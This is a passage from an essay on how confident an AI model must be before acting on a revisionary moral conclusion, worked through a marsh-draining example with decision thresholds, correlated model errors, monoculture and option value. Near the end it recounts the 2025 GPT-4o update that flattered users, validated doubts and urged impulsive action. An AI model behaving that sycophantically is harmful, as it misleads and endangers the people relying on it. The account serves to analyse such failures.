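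Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to this argument that if accepting a hypothesis requires judging how bad a mistake would be, then accepting hypotheses is not the scientist's job. Scientists, he argued, should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. One of his examples is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A hypothesis like this can bear on many choices, and a mistake would be worse in some than in others. A batch might be safe enough for laboratory animals but not for children, so a scientist deciding whether to accept the hypothesis has no single answer to how bad a mistake would be.

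Jeffrey's point applies to a model that advises 1,000 agencies. Suppose it gives the wetland conclusion a probability of 60 percent. An agency with an ordinary ditch, where H = 5 and B = 10, has a threshold of 0.33 and should go ahead, while an agency with the rare frog has a threshold of 0.9 and should not. Both can decide correctly if the model reports the 60 percent, but one of them will make a mistake if it reports only that it accepts or rejects the conclusion. A model that adopts a cautious standard and tells everyone that the argument fails therefore misleads some of the people the standard is meant to protect.

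Rudner rejected the proposal that scientists should only report probabilities, arguing that determining that a probability is 60 percent means accepting the hypothesis that it is 60 percent, which also requires a value judgment. This argument seems weak, because a person can be 60 percent confident of rain without first accepting a claim about their own confidence. If they did need to accept one, they would need another to support it, and so on without end.

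A narrower version is easier to defend. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by looking at how they have to communicate their results. An adviser often has to reduce complicated opinions to a short sentence. If a model reports "likely" instead of a figure, some agencies will take it to mean 60 percent and others 90. Each choice of word risks a different misunderstanding, so the harm each misunderstanding would cause is relevant to the choice.

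Some philosophers avoid the problem by separating belief from acceptance. L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), defined belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, whether or not one is willing to act on it. He defined acceptance as a policy of using a claim as a premise in deciding what to think or do. People can choose their premises but not what feels true to them. During a trial, a defence lawyer can accept that a client is innocent without believing it.

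*Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (Bratman, 1992) argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context but not in another, whether or not the person believes it. Someone planning a house may expect it to cost $300,000 but accept $350,000 when deciding whether they can afford to start. They are not pretending that the house will cost $350,000, and they would not use that figure in a bet with the builder.

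With this distinction, Rudner can be right about acceptance while evidence alone determines how confident a person should be. It also clarifies how revision thresholds can differ by purpose. A model that is 60 percent confident in the wetland conclusion could accept it as a premise when a philosophy student wants to explore its implications, but not when planning next month's drainage work. In planning the work, it might even accept the opposite premise, that the marshes are worth keeping, while thinking that this is probably false.

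### Whether the higher bar is Moorean

Refusing to act on a revisionary conclusion because the stakes are high is different from resisting it as G. E. Moore would, though the two may look alike. Moorean resistance compares the credibility of two claims, without considering harms or benefits. If stakes bear only on action, they can't make either claim more credible, so they can't give anyone a Moorean reason to reject an argument.

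The two agents would behave differently if the stakes fell. Suppose a cautious model gives the wetland conclusion a 60 percent chance of being right, and a Moorean model gives it 5 percent. If the threshold for acting is 67 percent, both leave the marsh alone. Then an engineer installs a gate that can restore the water within a day, which cuts the harm of a mistake from 20 to 5 and the threshold to 33 percent. The cautious model should now drain the marsh, and the Moorean should still refuse. If the question could be settled, the cautious model should also take an even one-dollar bet that the conclusion is right, while the Moorean should bet against it.

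They should also give different explanations. The cautious model can honestly tell an agency that the argument is probably sound but that draining is still too risky. If it said it found the argument unconvincing, it would misrepresent its reasons, and the agency might stop looking for cheaper or safer ways to act on the conclusion.

Mixing the two kinds of caution leads a model to count the same harm twice. Suppose it assigns the conclusion a probability of 70 percent, just above the threshold of 67 percent, then lowers that to 60 percent because an error would be so harmful. The threshold already accounts for that harm, so the model now rejects an action that the formula supports. A model may have separate grounds for doubt, such as a long record of clever arguments turning out to be wrong. Those grounds would justify lower confidence even if nothing depended on the answer.

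Pragmatic encroachment does not make the higher bar a form of Moorean resistance either. On Fantl and McGrath's version, high stakes can stop an agent from knowing that a revisionary conclusion is true, but they are not evidence that it is false. The stakes could change the comparison a Moorean makes only on Stanley's more radical version, where probabilities themselves vary with the stakes.

Encroachment can even undermine common-sense beliefs. Suppose someone is 95 percent sure that eating meat is fine. Giving it up would make things worse by 1 unit if eating meat is fine, but better by 99 if it is gravely wrong. They should therefore stop if the chance that it is wrong is above 1 percent, and they put that chance at 5 percent. By Fantl and McGrath's condition, they are then not justified in believing that eating meat is fine, because it isn't rational for them to act as if it were. A Moorean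 who says "I know that eating meat is fine" would lose that knowledge because of the stakes, even though the case for the revision is weak.

The higher bar for action is therefore a rule for deciding what to do. It can require a model to leave the marsh alone, but it is no reason to think the wetland argument is wrong.

### Accepting a conclusion only in discussion

In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2017) argues that fully believing something requires living accordingly, which casts doubt on the earlier suggestion that a model might believe a conclusion without acting on it. He describes Daniel, a graduate student who sincerely insists that low-wage workers deserve as much respect as professors. Yet Daniel defers to doctors and engineers, condescends to restaurant staff, and would usually think it rude for a badly dressed customer to interrupt a well-dressed one but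 not the reverse. Schwitzgebel places Daniel somewhere between believing in equal respect and not believing in it, and recommends calling his sincere intellectual endorsement a "judgment".

This is mainly a proposal about how to use the word "belief". Schwitzgebel thinks the mind is too untidy for any one definition to be the only correct one. He would use "belief", which he considers philosophers' most important word, for how people live in general, because he thinks that is the most important thing it could describe. Defining belief by the opinions people hold would, in his view, let them think too well of themselves for having fine opinions. Cohen's definition allows a person to believe something without being willing to act on it, so it would count Daniel as a believer, though Cohen and Schwitzgebel could agree about everything Daniel says, feels and does.

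A model that accepts the wetland conclusion only in discussion looks rather like Daniel. It defends the conclusion to a student but still restores a marsh. By Schwitzgebel's standard, it judges that the conclusion is right but does not fully believe it. Someone who wants AI models to follow moral arguments wherever they lead, but to act conservatively, is then asking them to judge freely without fully believing what they conclude. Whether one system can keep judgment and belief separate depends partly on how it works.

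But restraint alone doesn't show that the model is like Daniel, whose conduct conflicts with what he says. If a model thinks the conclusion is 60 percent likely and leaves the marsh alone because the threshold for acting is 67 percent, its conduct follows from its stated opinion. It may fully believe that the conclusion is probably right but still too uncertain to act on.

Schwitzgebel's test reveals more when the stakes are low. A model that really gives the argument a 60 percent chance of being right should let it influence choices that take little effort and do no harm. It might suggest a small study of how long young frogs survive, or mention the animals' welfare in a management plan before a student brings it up. If two pond designs cost the same and are otherwise equally good, it should lean towards the one that will produce fewer short, painful lives. These choices have low action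 thresholds, so a high threshold can't explain why a model would do none of this. It is more likely that the model was only ever repeating an argument.

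## Scale: when the number of decisions affected raises the threshold

A model that manages land for 1,000 agencies can do 1,000 times as much harm as a landowner with one marsh, but also 1,000 times as much good, so the ratio of harm to benefit and the action threshold stay the same. The earlier marsh had a harm of 20 and a benefit of 10, so the threshold for 1,000 like it is 20,000/30,000, which is still about 0.67. A landowner who is 70 percent confident in the wetland conclusion should drain the marsh, and nothing in the argument so far rules out an equally confident model draining all 1,000.

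Scale justifies putting more effort into finding the right answer. A study that costs 50 isn't worthwhile for a landowner with at most 20 at stake, but it is for a system that will apply the results to 1,000 marshes. After investigating, though, the system needs the same probability of being right as the landowner before it acts, unless mistakes do more harm together than they would separately or the decision-maker is risk-averse.

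### A thousand marshes

Suppose 1,000 agencies are each considering whether to lower the water in one marsh so that fewer short-lived animals are born there. Lowering the water does 1 unit of good if it is right. If it is wrong, because the animals' lives were worth living, it does 1 unit of harm, and the agency can later restock the marsh from healthy ones nearby. But if more than half of the decisions are wrong, too few healthy marshes remain to restock the rest, and the region loses a further 10,000 units.

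In the first version of the case, the marshes differ, each agency studies its own, and the agencies err independently. Each decision has probability p of being right. On average, the agencies gain 1,000p and lose 1,000(1 − p), for an ordinary net gain of 1,000(2p − 1). The further loss averages 10,000 times the chance that more than half of them are wrong. At p = 0.6, the ordinary net gain is 200. About 400 decisions will be wrong, give or take about 15, and the chance of more than 500 is less than one in a billion. The further loss matters only when p is close to a half. At p = 0.53, the ordinary net gain is 60, but there is almost a 3 percent chance of losing the 10,000, an average loss of more than 250. The threshold is about 0.54, slightly above the 0.5 that would apply without the further loss.

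In the second version, one model decides for all 1,000 agencies and relies on a single premise about animals' lives, so it is right everywhere or wrong everywhere. Acting gains 1,000 if the premise is true and loses 11,000 if it is false. The model should act only if 1,000p > 11,000(1 − p), so p must exceed 11/12, or about 0.92. At p = 0.6, the expected gain is 600 and the expected loss is 4,400.

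The big increase in the threshold requires both the shared mistake and the further loss. Without the further loss, the threshold for the single model would be 0.5. The figure of 0.92 also depends on the invented size of that loss. If it were 1,000 instead of 10,000, the threshold would be 0.67.

A model that is only 60 percent confident could instead lower the water in just 500 marshes. It would then make at most 500 mistakes, too few to cause the further loss, and its expected gain would be 100. In a case like this, scale is a reason to act in fewer places, which the model can do without becoming more confident first.

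That option requires a way to keep count. In practice, each agency might run its own copy of the model, and each copy would apply a threshold of 0.5 to a single marsh, with 1 to gain and 1 to lose. At 60 percent confidence, all 1,000 copies would lower the water for the same reason. The expected result is a net loss of 3,800, even though each copy calculated the odds for its own marsh correctly. To avoid this, each copy has to account for what would happen if every copy with the same evidence made the same choice.

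### Choosing for one agency or for all of them

An agency with a single marsh might want better odds than the formula requires because it dislikes gambling. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks whether an artificial agent should share that attitude. The answer depends on whom the agent is deciding for, which is often unclear. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. The agent might stand in for its individual users or the people it replaces, or for the designers and regulators who control the behavior of many such agents.

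Thoma imagines an automated centre that can send a rescue team to only one of two accidents. At Accident 1, the team will certainly save one person. At Accident 2, it has a 50 percent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. A risk-neutral centre, which judges a gamble by its average result, would choose Accident 2, because the team would save 1.5 people there on average. But many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma thinks this choice is neither irrational nor immoral.

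A designer must decide how the centre will handle this choice every time it comes up. Over 100 such choices, always going to Accident 1 saves exactly 100 people. Always going to Accident 2 saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 percent chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that playing safe would be unreasonable over so many choices. The centre may avoid risk if it stands in for individual rescuers, but it should be risk-neutral if it stands in for its designer. If the same is true of decisions about marshes, a larger number of decisions is a reason for less caution.

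Thoma explicitly assumes that the 100 rescues are independent. Suppose instead that every rescue at Accident 2 depends on the same new cutting tool, which has a 50 percent chance of working. Always going to Accident 2 then saves either 300 people or nobody. The average is still 150, but the chance of doing worse than the safe policy rises from under 0.5 percent to 50 percent, because repeating the choice now puts more lives at stake without making failure less likely.

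If a moral premise drives every decision, an error in it affects them all, as with the cutting tool. Other risks in the wetland case average out, such as the chance that a particular sluice gate leaks. A designer can therefore be risk-neutral about leaking gates and still be cautious about the premise.

If we leave out the further loss of 10,000, someone who minds losing 1 unit twice as much as they value gaining 1 has a threshold of 0.67 for a single marsh. For 1,000 marshes with independent errors, the threshold is barely above 0.5, because the total is then almost certain to be a gain. If one premise decides all 1,000, the threshold goes back up to 0.67. The shared premise removes the safety that large numbers would have provided, but it doesn't make the designer more cautious than the owner of one marsh.

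The designer needs more confidence than that owner only if the designer minds a loss of 1,000 more than 1,000 times as much as a loss of 1. Many people feel this way about money, and will bet a dollar at odds they would refuse if the stake were their house. It is less clear whether this attitude is reasonable for moral losses. If each wrongly altered marsh matters equally and there is no further loss, the thousandth is no worse than the first.

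Thoma also discusses what an artificial agent should do when it chooses for other people without knowing how they feel about risk. One attractive principle is to adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. On this principle, a model acting for 1,000 agencies would need better odds than a landowner altering their own marsh, but so would a human official acting for the same agencies. The main objection is that cautious choices almost certainly do worse in total when the risks are independent. When the choices all rest on the same premise, nobody can be nearly certain that caution will do worse, so the objection is weaker. Thoma does not think it obvious whose perspective a designer should take, and suggests that the answer may depend on the context.

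### Whether different models make different mistakes

Using several models can lower the threshold if they err independently. Suppose ten such models each advise 100 agencies. More than half of the decisions will be wrong only if at least six of the models are wrong, so the threshold falls from 0.92 to about 0.71.

Real models are less independent than this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the first leaderboard, where most questions had nine wrong options, pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent expected by chance. On the second, where each question had three wrong options, they agreed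 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a job market. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed their top quarter of applicants, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3 percent would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants may have been poor candidates, so shared error may not explain the whole gap.

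The leaderboard figures don't show how often two models are wrong at the same time. That matters most in the wetland case, because if the only possible answers are yes and no, two models that are both wrong always agree.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected. Kohli calculated the number of effective independent votes by dividing the number of judges, k, by 1 + (k − 1)r, where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With r = 0.39, nine judges amount to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with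 the same correlation could never raise the number above 2.6. Human annotators were not fully independent either, but they came closer, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three sets of sentences Kohli used.

Even the average correlation between pairs of models can understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems (5.2 percent), but a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3 percent. With so few shared failures, the 5.2 percent figure is a rough estimate. The gap matters in the wetland case, where simultaneous failure triggers the further loss.

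Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how much of this similarity is a fault in the models. Two models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will make many of the same mistakes, even if nothing else connects them. When Jo and colleagues accounted for each question's difficulty, much of the excess correlation in the leaderboard data disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that every model got wrong because of a shared flaw would look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the shared errors seemed to vanish, but the errors reappeared as they added other companies' models for comparison.

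This dispute doesn't affect the threshold for a group of models. If all ten models misjudge the marshes, the region loses just as much whether they share a flaw or the question is hard. The dispute does affect the comparison with people, because people also get hard questions wrong.

Moral questions are harder to study because there is no agreed list of correct answers. The available evidence concerns how much models agree, and some of it differs from the results on factual questions. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave many models a questionnaire about moral values such as fairness and loyalty. The models differed from one another and from a representative sample of people, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. If this applies to revisionary arguments too, using several models may protect the marshes better than the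 leaderboard results suggest.

Even a single model may reach different verdicts in different languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports tests of 13 models in six languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Spanish. The models' moral judgments varied substantially with the language, although the reasoning behind them was more similar. A model that served agencies in several countries might therefore drain marshes in one and spare them in another. That inconsistency would limit the damage from a mistake, but it isn't a reliable safeguard, and the answer to a moral question shouldn't depend on the language in which it is asked.

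### People who share a mistake

Human agencies don't err independently either. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate the chances of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which is much lower but well above zero.

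A simple model converts these figures into thresholds for the 1,000 marshes. Suppose that, with probability c, all the agencies rely on one source and are therefore all right or all wrong. Otherwise, they err independently. The correlation between any two agencies' errors is then c. Unless c is very close to zero, the threshold is approximately (1 + 10c)/(2 + 10c).

| Correlation between two agencies' errors | Action threshold |
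|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 |
| 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.92 |

The table suggests that comparing 0.92 with 0.54 exaggerates the difference between a model and a group of people. If human land managers' errors were about as correlated as human forecasters' errors, the managers' threshold would be between 0.67 and 0.80. Other patterns of error with the same correlation would give somewhat different thresholds, and forecasting errors may be a poor guide to moral ones.

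People's decisions can be highly correlated when they accept the same argument. The lower 48 US states lost about half of their wetlands between the 1780s and the 1980s, partly because landowners, engineers and legislators widely regarded swamps as unhealthy wasteland. From 1849, Congress gave swampland to the states to encourage them to drain it. Thousands of people made these decisions separately, but the same belief about swamps influenced many of them.

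If a philosopher's article persuades 1,000 land managers, they will all be wrong together if its moral premise is false, so they need the same 0.92 as the model. If it persuades 500 or fewer and the rest leave their marshes alone, the further loss can't happen, and the threshold is 0.5. The threshold depends on how many agencies will act on the same premise, whether they get it from a model or a journal. A human land manager who reads an obscure article can usually assume that few others will act on it, but a copy of a widely used model can't, because the same argument has probably persuaded the other copies too.

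### One system or many

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain kind. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field has the same crop. Hedden and Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that this analogy has made people too worried. Their main example is hiring.

The most common objection to algorithmic monoculture, in which every firm uses the same algorithm, is that a person the algorithm ranks low will be unable to find work anywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs stays the same, so the same number of people end up without one. Someone who comes second at the first firm may come first at the next, because the winner has already taken a job. They also reject the objection that monoculture stops people from improving their prospects through effort, since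 a sensible algorithm would take account of new qualifications.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Several decision-makers with separate evidence know more between them than any one of them does, and they also try more things. To illustrate this, Hedden and Raghavan describe people who repeatedly choose between two slot machines and always play the one that has paid better so far. If the better machine has an unlucky start, people who share all their results may abandon it for good. Separate groups that don't share results are less likely to all give up on it, so together they are more likely to find out which machine is better. Similarly, if one model leaves every marsh alone, nobody will learn what lowering the water would have done, and if it lowers the water everywhere, no untouched marshes will remain for comparison.

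A single system can recover some of this information by combining many separate judgments before it decides. Hedden and Raghavan found in simulations that such a system chose better job candidates than either an ordinary monoculture or a collection of separate algorithms. For the marshes, combining judgments would leave the threshold at 0.92 but make it easier to reach. Suppose 51 people each have an independent 60 percent chance of judging the wetland argument correctly. Their majority verdict will be right about 93 percent of the time, so a model that relied only on that verdict would just clear the threshold. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that collecting so many separate judgments may be impractical. This method would also fail if all 51 people had formed their opinions by asking the same model.

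Faults may be easier to find in a single system than in many algorithms, where an unfair result can come from a complicated interaction that nobody may be able to trace. They can also be corrected together. If 1,000 agencies use the same model and a regulator discovers that it has a false premise about frogs, the regulator can correct it for all of them at once, while 1,000 land managers with the same false belief would each need persuading. But someone has to find the fault before the model has acted on it at every agency.

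Part of this defence of monoculture doesn't apply to marshes. Two firms can't hire the same person, so firms that agree about every candidate still have to hire different people. Hedden and Raghavan point out that film awards lack this protection, since every jury could honour the same actor. Marshes lack it too, because one agency's decision to lower the water doesn't stop the next agency from making the same mistake.

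Separate systems also have problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one AI agent serving a whole group of users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Its 77 scenarios covered four simulated settings where the users had to share something limited, such as a clinic's calendar. In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30 percent if they could message each other and 7 percent if they couldn't. In another setting, the single agent honoured a user's special request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the teams did.

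Some of these problems were fixable. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's 84.3 percent without them. The experiments measured how well the agents reached a given goal. A single agent with a mistaken goal might do more damage because it coordinates so well.

Even so, the results matter for the marshes, because avoiding the further loss depends partly on coordination. One system serving every agency can keep count and stop at 500. Separate copies of a model can't do this without some contact, and their similarity makes the problem worse. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running the same model had to spread their requests well enough to complete eight jobs. Groups using a model called Sol completed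 5.1 jobs on average when all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, and 7.3 when each agent saw a different number. Across all groups, the total number of requests for the most popular option hardly changed, but those requests were spread more evenly between groups. Agents running Haiku, however, chose the same option whatever numbers they saw.

The agencies could do the same by numbering their copies from 1 to 1,000 and letting only the even-numbered ones lower the water. Each copy would still be 60 percent confident, but if lowering the water turned out to be wrong, the agencies could restock those marshes from the 500 left untouched.

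## Irreversibility and the value of waiting

The 500 untouched marshes can supply restocking, and they also leave the agencies free to lower the water there later if the conclusion turns out to be right. Option value is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. Descartes wanted to preserve it when he avoided promises that would still bind him after his judgment had improved. The thresholds so far leave out option value because they were set as if the only choices were to act now or never.

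### How economists came to value an open choice

Economists worked out the idea while studying decisions about land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would have destroyed public forests. A planner might replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and then compare the totals. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral.

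Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached a similar result for land that someone can either preserve or develop. A simple version appears in Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. There are two periods, and development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the owner learns how much development and preservation are each worth. An owner who has preserved the land can then pick whichever is better. An owner who fixes the whole plan at the outset has to pick whichever looks better on average. If D and P are the uncertain values of development and preservation in the second period, then

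E[max(D, P)] ≥ max(E[D], E[P])

The average of the best outcomes is at least as high as the best of the average outcomes, and the difference between them is the option value. Fisher admits that he and "generations of benefit/cost analysts" ignored it in the past.

In the earlier marsh example, draining brings a benefit of 10 if the model is right and a harm of 20 if it is wrong. If the model is 70 percent confident and has to decide today, its best option is to drain, for an average gain of 1. If it could find out the truth first, it would gain 10 in 70 percent of cases and lose nothing in the rest, for an average gain of 7. Finding out first is therefore worth 6.

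Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Suppose a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now, and from next year it will sell for either $300 or $100, with equal chances. At 10 percent interest, building today is worth $600 on average, so the usual rule is to build. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about $773. Dixit and Pindyck compare the opportunity to build to a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price without the obligation to do so. Building uses up that right, and the firm should count the loss as part of the cost.

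Li (2026) argues in *Metis AI* that AI systems designed to maximise expected value will undervalue this flexibility and commit too early. This seems to misidentify the error, because expected value alone favours waiting in both examples. The planners' mistake was to leave "wait and see" out of the options they compared, and a model can include it.

Some AI models do seem to include irreversibility among the relevant considerations. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to write criteria for judging answers to moral dilemmas, and compared these with criteria written by philosophers. For a dilemma about intervening in the climate, one model's criteria covered irreversibility, partial deployment and monitoring, which the philosopher's criteria left out. But it is easier for a model to list irreversibility as a consideration than to give it the right weight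 in a decision.

### The cost of delay replaces the benefit

Suppose that waiting one period would reveal for certain whether the wetland conclusion is right. If it is right, the model drains the marsh a period late and loses an amount c of the benefit, because more animals live short, painful lives in the meantime. If it is wrong, the model leaves the marsh alone and loses nothing. With probability p of being right, the average results are:

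- acting now: pB − (1 − p)H
- waiting: p(B − c)

Acting now is better when pB − (1 − p)H is greater than p(B − c). The term pB appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves pc > (1 − p)H. Collecting the terms in p gives the threshold for acting now:

p > H/(H + c)

This is the earlier formula with the loss from delay, c, in place of the benefit, B. B drops out because a correct conclusion eventually brings the benefit whether the model acts now or waits, so acting now only avoids the loss c.

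| Situation, with B = 10 | Harm of a mistake (H) | Cost of delay (c) | Threshold for acting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chance to wait | 20 | – | 0.67 |
| Waiting is cheap | 20 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Waiting is expensive | 20 | 8 | 0.71 |
| Mistake is mostly reversible, waiting is cheap | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

If the loss from delay rises to 10 units, waiting loses the whole benefit and is no better than never acting, so the threshold returns to 0.67. If instead finding out loses a further 1 unit whatever the answer, the threshold falls from 0.91 to about 0.86.

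At 70 percent confidence and a loss of 2 from delay, waiting is worth 5.6 and draining now is worth 1. At 95 percent confidence, waiting is worth 7.6 and draining now is worth 8.5, so the model should go ahead.

The higher threshold applies only to acting immediately. A model that waits at 70 percent confidence will still drain the marsh next year if the conclusion holds up. Option value also gives it a reason to keep investigating conclusions it thinks are probably false. At 30 percent confidence, draining now would lose 11 on average, but waiting to find out is still worth 2.4.

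### Whether time settles moral questions

According to the OECD, the value of delaying an irreversible commitment depends on uncertainty about its results and on an opportunity to learn more. For moral conclusions, the opportunity to learn is doubtful. A forecaster eventually sees what happened, but as Carlsmith points out in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, nobody ever gets that kind of feedback in ethics. People can watch moral opinion change and see where agreement forms, but the agreed view could still be wrong.

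Li distinguishes missing information from conflicting interpretations of the same information, and holds that more data can help only when information is missing. If two people know everything about a vole's life and still disagree about whether it was worth living, studying voles for another year won't help them agree.

This is a serious problem for any model that assumes the truth will be known by a set date. But waiting can be useful without settling the question, as long as it might expose a mistake. Suppose that if the wetland argument is wrong, a year of replies has a chance q of revealing the error, and that the AI system will drain the marsh if nobody finds one. Waiting then loses pc on average and avoids an average harm of q(1 − p)H. The threshold for acting now becomes qH/(qH + c) or the now-or-never threshold of 0.67, whichever is higher.

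With H = 20, B = 10 and c = 2, a 50% chance of catching the error gives a threshold of 0.83. A chance of 20% or less gives 0.67, the same as if the model couldn't wait. In general, the option to wait raises the threshold only if the chance of catching an error is greater than c/B, the share of the benefit that the delay would lose.

The first year of replies to a new argument may well do better than one in five, since other philosophers are looking for mistakes, some of which are easy to spot. Replies in the tenth year are less promising. A model that is still waiting after critics have run out of new objections has in effect decided not to act.

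Many moral arguments also contain factual claims that research can test. Suppose the wetland conclusion is right only if two independent premises are true: the factual claim that most marsh animals live short, painful lives, and the moral claim that it would be better for such lives not to begin. If the model assigns a probability of 75 percent to the factual claim and 90 percent to the moral claim, the probability that both are true is 67.5 percent, and draining now is worth only 0.25 on average. If a year's study would settle the facts but lower the benefit of draining by 2, waiting is worth 3.9 on average, even though the study leaves the moral doubt unchanged.

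If the model is instead 90 percent sure of the facts and 75 percent sure of the moral claim, draining now is still worth 0.25, but waiting for the same study is worth only 0.9. A model should therefore check that its doubts are about the frogs, rather than the moral claim, before it waits for evidence about them.

### Learning by trying

Waiting doesn't always bring new information. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. But people may learn some facts about marshes only by lowering the water in one.

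In that case, a landowner who has one marsh and can't learn from others gains nothing by waiting, so the threshold stays at 0.67. A model that manages 1,000 marshes can drain ten, study them for a year, and then decide about the other 990. At 70 percent confidence, draining all 1,000 at once gains 1,000 on average, ignoring the further loss from too many mistakes. If the trial reveals the truth and the delay costs 2 per marsh, starting with ten gains about 5,550 on average. The model should drain everything at once only if it is more than 91 percent confident.

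One reason a deployed system needs better grounds than a lone landowner is that it can experiment on a small part of what it controls, so it gives up more by committing everything at once. The same applies to a government ministry with 1,000 marshes, or to a landowner who could watch the neighbours try it first.

A trial has to teach something useful, though. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models how companies adopt AI and finds that a pilot beats waiting only when the value of what the company learns exceeds the cost. Draining ten marshes might show whether fewer young frogs starve, but not whether a short life with some pain in it is bad. People can also draw the wrong lesson from a trial if they measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

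### What a quick reversal leaves behind

That month, OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on a small number of users, who liked it. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*) that these users were also more likely to come back to it daily. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It trusted the users' reactions and released the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls that decision "the wrong call".

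OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT‑4o on Friday, April 25. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

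The episode shows how quickly a company can correct a deployed system, although the update's fault was in the model's manner and was unrelated to revisionary ethics.

Restoring the old version changed only ChatGPT's later responses. Anyone who had sent a furious message or quit a job with the model's encouragement still faced the consequences.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, which dated from March, was also one of those that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called too sycophantic. The company didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases were not confined to the few days of the April update, so the update can't account for all of them, and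 they suggest that going back one version left much of the danger in place.

In August, OpenAI switched to a less validating default model, and some users complained that they had lost a friend. By then, the validating behaviour was harder to correct because people had grown attached to it.

The threshold of 0.5 for a mostly reversible mistake therefore assumes that someone notices the mistake while it is still easy to reverse. Suppose a mistake does 2 units of harm if someone notices it in time and 20 if nobody does, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The average harm is then 11, and with a loss of 2 from delay, the threshold rises to about 0.85. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery in April because it was absurd. It told one person who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. A model that had become slightly too ready to discount the interests of future people,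 for example, might draw no complaints for years.

### From lost afternoons to lost species

The threshold depends on how much harm remains after people have done what they reasonably can to repair it. In a broader sense, every action is irreversible. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein 2008) gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and can never get the afternoon back. If every lost afternoon counted as irreversible harm, the term would be useless.

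Draining a marsh that has a working gate is almost fully reversible, since someone can let the water back in within a day. If people build houses on the drained land, reflooding it would be just as easy physically, but the residents would fight the plan and the agency would have to compensate them, so H would be much higher.

Entrenched institutions are an extreme case of this. Every US state has two senators, whatever its population, and the Constitution forbids taking away a state's equal vote without its consent. The arrangement persists because the small states that benefit from it can refuse to change it, even though the change would require no new technology and hardly any money. A model that helped design an institution around a mistaken moral conclusion might create a group of people with the motive and the power to protect the mistake.

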